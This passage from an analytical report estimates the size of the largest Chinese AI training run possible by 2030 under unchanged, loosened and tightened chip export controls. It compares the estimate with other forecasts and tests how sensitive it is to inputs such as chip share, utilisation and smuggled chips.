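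Under unchanged policy, training for longer would not close the gap. To finish in 2030, a nine-month run would have to start by the beginning of April, so it could not use the chips made that year. The remaining 9 million H100e would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Under looser controls, 28 million chips could perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in about four months, so a six-month run could exceed that total.

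No government could come close to these ceilings. Reaching them would require shutting down every AI service in China for three months, linking chips in Malaysia with chips in Inner Mongolia, and combining Nvidia's software with that of a dozen Chinese brands. A pooled run, which has perhaps a 5% chance of happening by 2030, could more realistically use at most a quarter of the chip stock. Under unchanged controls, that is 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP, close to the high estimate for a single company and about a sixth of the central estimate for the American run.

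The AI Futures Project expected concentrating chips to matter much more. In its scenario, China has 15% of the world's computing power and puts two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world total, into one national project. The leading American project has 15% to 20%, only a modest lead. Ten percent of a world stock of 450 million H100e would be 45 million, nearly four times China's total in the unchanged case and 1.6 times its central total in the loosened one. The scenario therefore requires both a pooling effort that hasn't begun and several times more chips than China seems likely to get.

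### Growth trends and other forecasts

Extending past growth is a check that doesn't depend on counting chips. Besides the yearly growth of 2.9 times for the ten largest Chinese runs, Epoch AI found growth of 3.1 times for the single largest, and a different way of fitting the trend gave 3.5 times. The result also depends on the starting point:

| Yearly growth | From 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2026 | From Doubao-pro, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, six years before the end of 2030 |
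|---|---|---|
| 2.9 times | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁸ |
| 3.1 times | 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 × 10²⁸ |
| 3.5 times | 7.5 × 10²⁷ | 4.6 × 10²⁸ |

Starting from the end of 2026 gives results close to the central estimates for the unchanged and loosened cases. The results from Doubao-pro are several times higher because they assume growth never slowed, although no known Chinese run has stayed on that trend. They also need an implausible number of chips. In 8-bit arithmetic, 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would take 23% of the chip stock projected under unchanged controls for 90 days, and 4.6 × 10²⁸ would take 71%.

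Growth could also stay slow. The central estimate for the end of 2026 is only twice the size of Doubao-pro's run, which implies that runs grow by a factor of 1.4 a year. Four more years at that rate would give a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the low end of the tightened case. That seems too pessimistic, since the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs in DeepSeek's plan would alone support a run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic.

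The estimate under unchanged controls implies that the largest run grows 2.8-fold a year from the end of 2026. Of the 65-fold increase, a factor of 4.3 comes from having more chips than at the end of 2025, a factor of 2 from 8-bit arithmetic, and the remaining factor of about 7.5 from using 5% of the country's chips for one run instead of 0.7%. If developers still used 0.7%, the largest run would be only about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The forecast therefore depends as much on Chinese developers using a larger share of the chips for one run as on how many chips they get.

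Published forecasts of Chinese computing power cover national totals, not individual training runs. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects about 370 gigawatts of AI compute worldwide in 2031, with China's share rising from about 11% to 15%. China's current share of world compute is less than half as large when measured in H100 equivalents (H100e) as in gigawatts. If that ratio holds, 15% of the gigawatts would correspond to about 6.5% of the H100e, or 29 million out of 450 million worldwide. A training run using 5% of China's stock would then reach 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, slightly more than the central estimate under looser controls.

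That forecast counts chips that China owns, and China would own only about 11 million H100e in the unchanged case. The disagreement is about whether China's share of the world's chips will rise or fall. Counting all sources, it would fall from 14% at the end of 2025 to under 3% in mid-2030. The drop is steep because the world stock would double every year, while Huawei would make about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. Epoch AI similarly thought in April 2026 that the American lead in compute was unlikely to narrow much within two to three years, but was less sure about later years. If American chip production grows more slowly than expected, China's share will fall less, but the largest American run will probably be smaller too.

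Morgan Stanley's forecast for Chinese chipmaking is closer to the figures here. According to index.vn, the bank expects China to make 50,000 advanced wafers a month in 2030, with a yield of about 50%. At roughly 17 H100e per wafer, that is 10 million H100e a year if every wafer goes to AI chips, or 5 million if half do. The unchanged case assumes 7.5 million for the year, of which 3 million arrive in time.

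The bank's sales forecast leads to a similar estimate. The bank expects a Chinese market of $51 billion for AI chips in 2030, with 76% of that, or about $39 billion, going to chips made in China. At Epoch AI's assumed price of about $20,000 for an Ascend 950DT, that would buy 1.9 million chips. If the 2030 model is eight times as fast as the 950, as Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 980, those chips would equal almost 8 million H100e. Prices may well rise with speed, which would reduce this number. The bank has also been too cautious before. It expected Chinese cloud companies to invest $130 billion in 2030, less than Moody's expects leading Chinese technology companies to spend in 2026.

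The IDC projection reported by Tao is much lower, at 2,782 exaflops for 2028, or about 2.8 million H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The unchanged case has more than twice that inside the mainland by the end of 2028, including the older chips. IDC's figure for 2025 was too low compared with the official count, so its 2028 projection is weak evidence that the totals here are too high.

### Which inputs matter most

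The next table shows how the estimate of 3.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP for the unchanged case shifts as each input changes in turn, with the others kept at their central values.

| Input | Values tried | Largest run (FLOP) | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chips in one run | 1% to 15% | 6.5 × 10²⁶ to 9.8 × 10²⁷ | 15 |
| Length of the run | 60 to 180 days | 2.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁷ | 2.6 |
| Chinese-made chips | 4 to 15 million H100e | 1.9 to 4.9 × 10²⁷ | 2.5 |
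| Utilisation | 23% to 50% | 2.1 to 4.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.2 |
| Arithmetic | 16-bit or 8-bit | 1.6 to 3.3 × 10²⁷ | 2.0 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.8 to 5.5 million H100e | 2.9 to 4.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 |
| Working life of chips | Three years to no retirement | 2.8 to 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 |
| Chips abroad | 0.3 to 3 million H100e | 3.1 to 3.8 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 |
| Chips with slower memory | None to 2.7 million H100e | 3.3 to 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 1.2 |
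| Legal imports | 0 to 0.7 million H100e | 3.2 to 3.4 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 |

The share of China's chips used in a single training run affects the estimate far more than any other input. There is also less direct evidence for it than for any other input, because Chinese developers seldom disclose how they divide their chips. A reliable report that ByteDance had used a tenth of the country's chips for one model would change the estimate more than any new figure for Huawei's production.

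Doubling the length of the run from 90 to 180 days would increase its total compute about 1.7 times, rather than the 2 times expected from a fixed cluster, because the run would have to start by early July and would miss the chips made in the second quarter of 2030. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier models has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020 and expects runs longer than roughly nine months to be uneconomic. A Chinese developer short of chips has more reason than an American one to train for longer, although its model would then be older when it came out.

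Assumed utilisation ranges from 23%, the figure implied by estimates for a cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs, to 50% for a well-tuned cluster. The central figure of 35% is generous for a cluster of Huawei chips today and assumes that Huawei's software improves by 2030, partly through work like DeepSeek's. Without that improvement, the run in the unchanged case would be about a third smaller. The loosened case depends less on better Huawei software, because two-thirds of its chips are American designs running Nvidia's software or something equally mature.

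The estimate leaves out chips with slower memory made after 2026. If Huawei kept making 750,000 of them a year, as it planned for 2026, and each was twice as fast as today's, they would total 2.7 million H100e by mid-2030. Forecasters have mostly underestimated Huawei because they ignored such substitutes, so the central figure for Chinese-made chips is more likely too low than too high.

In the loosened case, the size of the largest run depends more on the number of chips abroad than on the number of Chinese-made chips. Varying chips abroad from 4 to 23 million H100e changes the largest run from 5.5 × 10²⁷ to 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Varying Chinese-made chips from 4 to 15 million changes it from 6.3 × 10²⁷ to 9.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

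### Where the three cases overlap

A run of between 1 × 10²⁷ and 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP is possible under all three policies, and the central estimates for all three fall in this range. The size of the largest Chinese run in 2030 might therefore be weak evidence of whether the controls worked. A run below 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP would suggest that controls were tightened or that developers preferred small runs. A run above 1.8 × 10²⁸ FLOP would suggest that controls were loosened or that China pooled its computing power in a national effort.

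The overlap between the three estimates makes policy look less important than it is. Much of the uncertainty comes from factors that would be similar in every case, such as how ambitious ByteDance is or how well its engineers use their chips. If ByteDance used 10% of the national stock, for example, all three estimates would double. With the other inputs equal, a run in the loosened case is 2.3 times larger than in the unchanged case and 5 times larger than in the tightened one.

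That difference would shrink somewhat, because developers would concentrate their chips when supply is short and serve more customers when it is plentiful. If one run took 7% of the stock in the tightened case and 4% in the loosened case, the central estimates would be 2.1 × 10²⁷ and 6.0 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a difference of about threefold instead of fivefold. These shares are only illustrations, but the difference seems likely to shrink.

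No single policy is likely to last until 2030. According to The Vanguard USA, the November 2026 rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, which was never enforced, less than two years after its publication. A mix of policies would give results between the three cases. If both governments allowed H200 sales at the loosened case's central rate of 1.7 million a year in 2027 and 2028 and then stopped them, China would keep about 3.4 million H100e, and its largest run would be about 4.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If Washington kept the present rules until 2029 and then reopened foreign data centres, Chinese developers might rent 4 million H100e by mid-2030, the low figure for the loosened case, and the largest run would be about 4.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

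Allowing chip rentals would take effect faster than allowing chip sales, but a later government could reverse it more easily. Chips sold in 2027 will still be in China in 2030 whatever the next president decides. Chinese developers could regain access to rented chips within months of a change in the rules, and lose it just as quickly. Controls on chipmaking tools take the longest to have an effect. A ban on these tools that began in 2029 would hardly affect the largest run of 2030, because the factories would already have made most of the chips for it.
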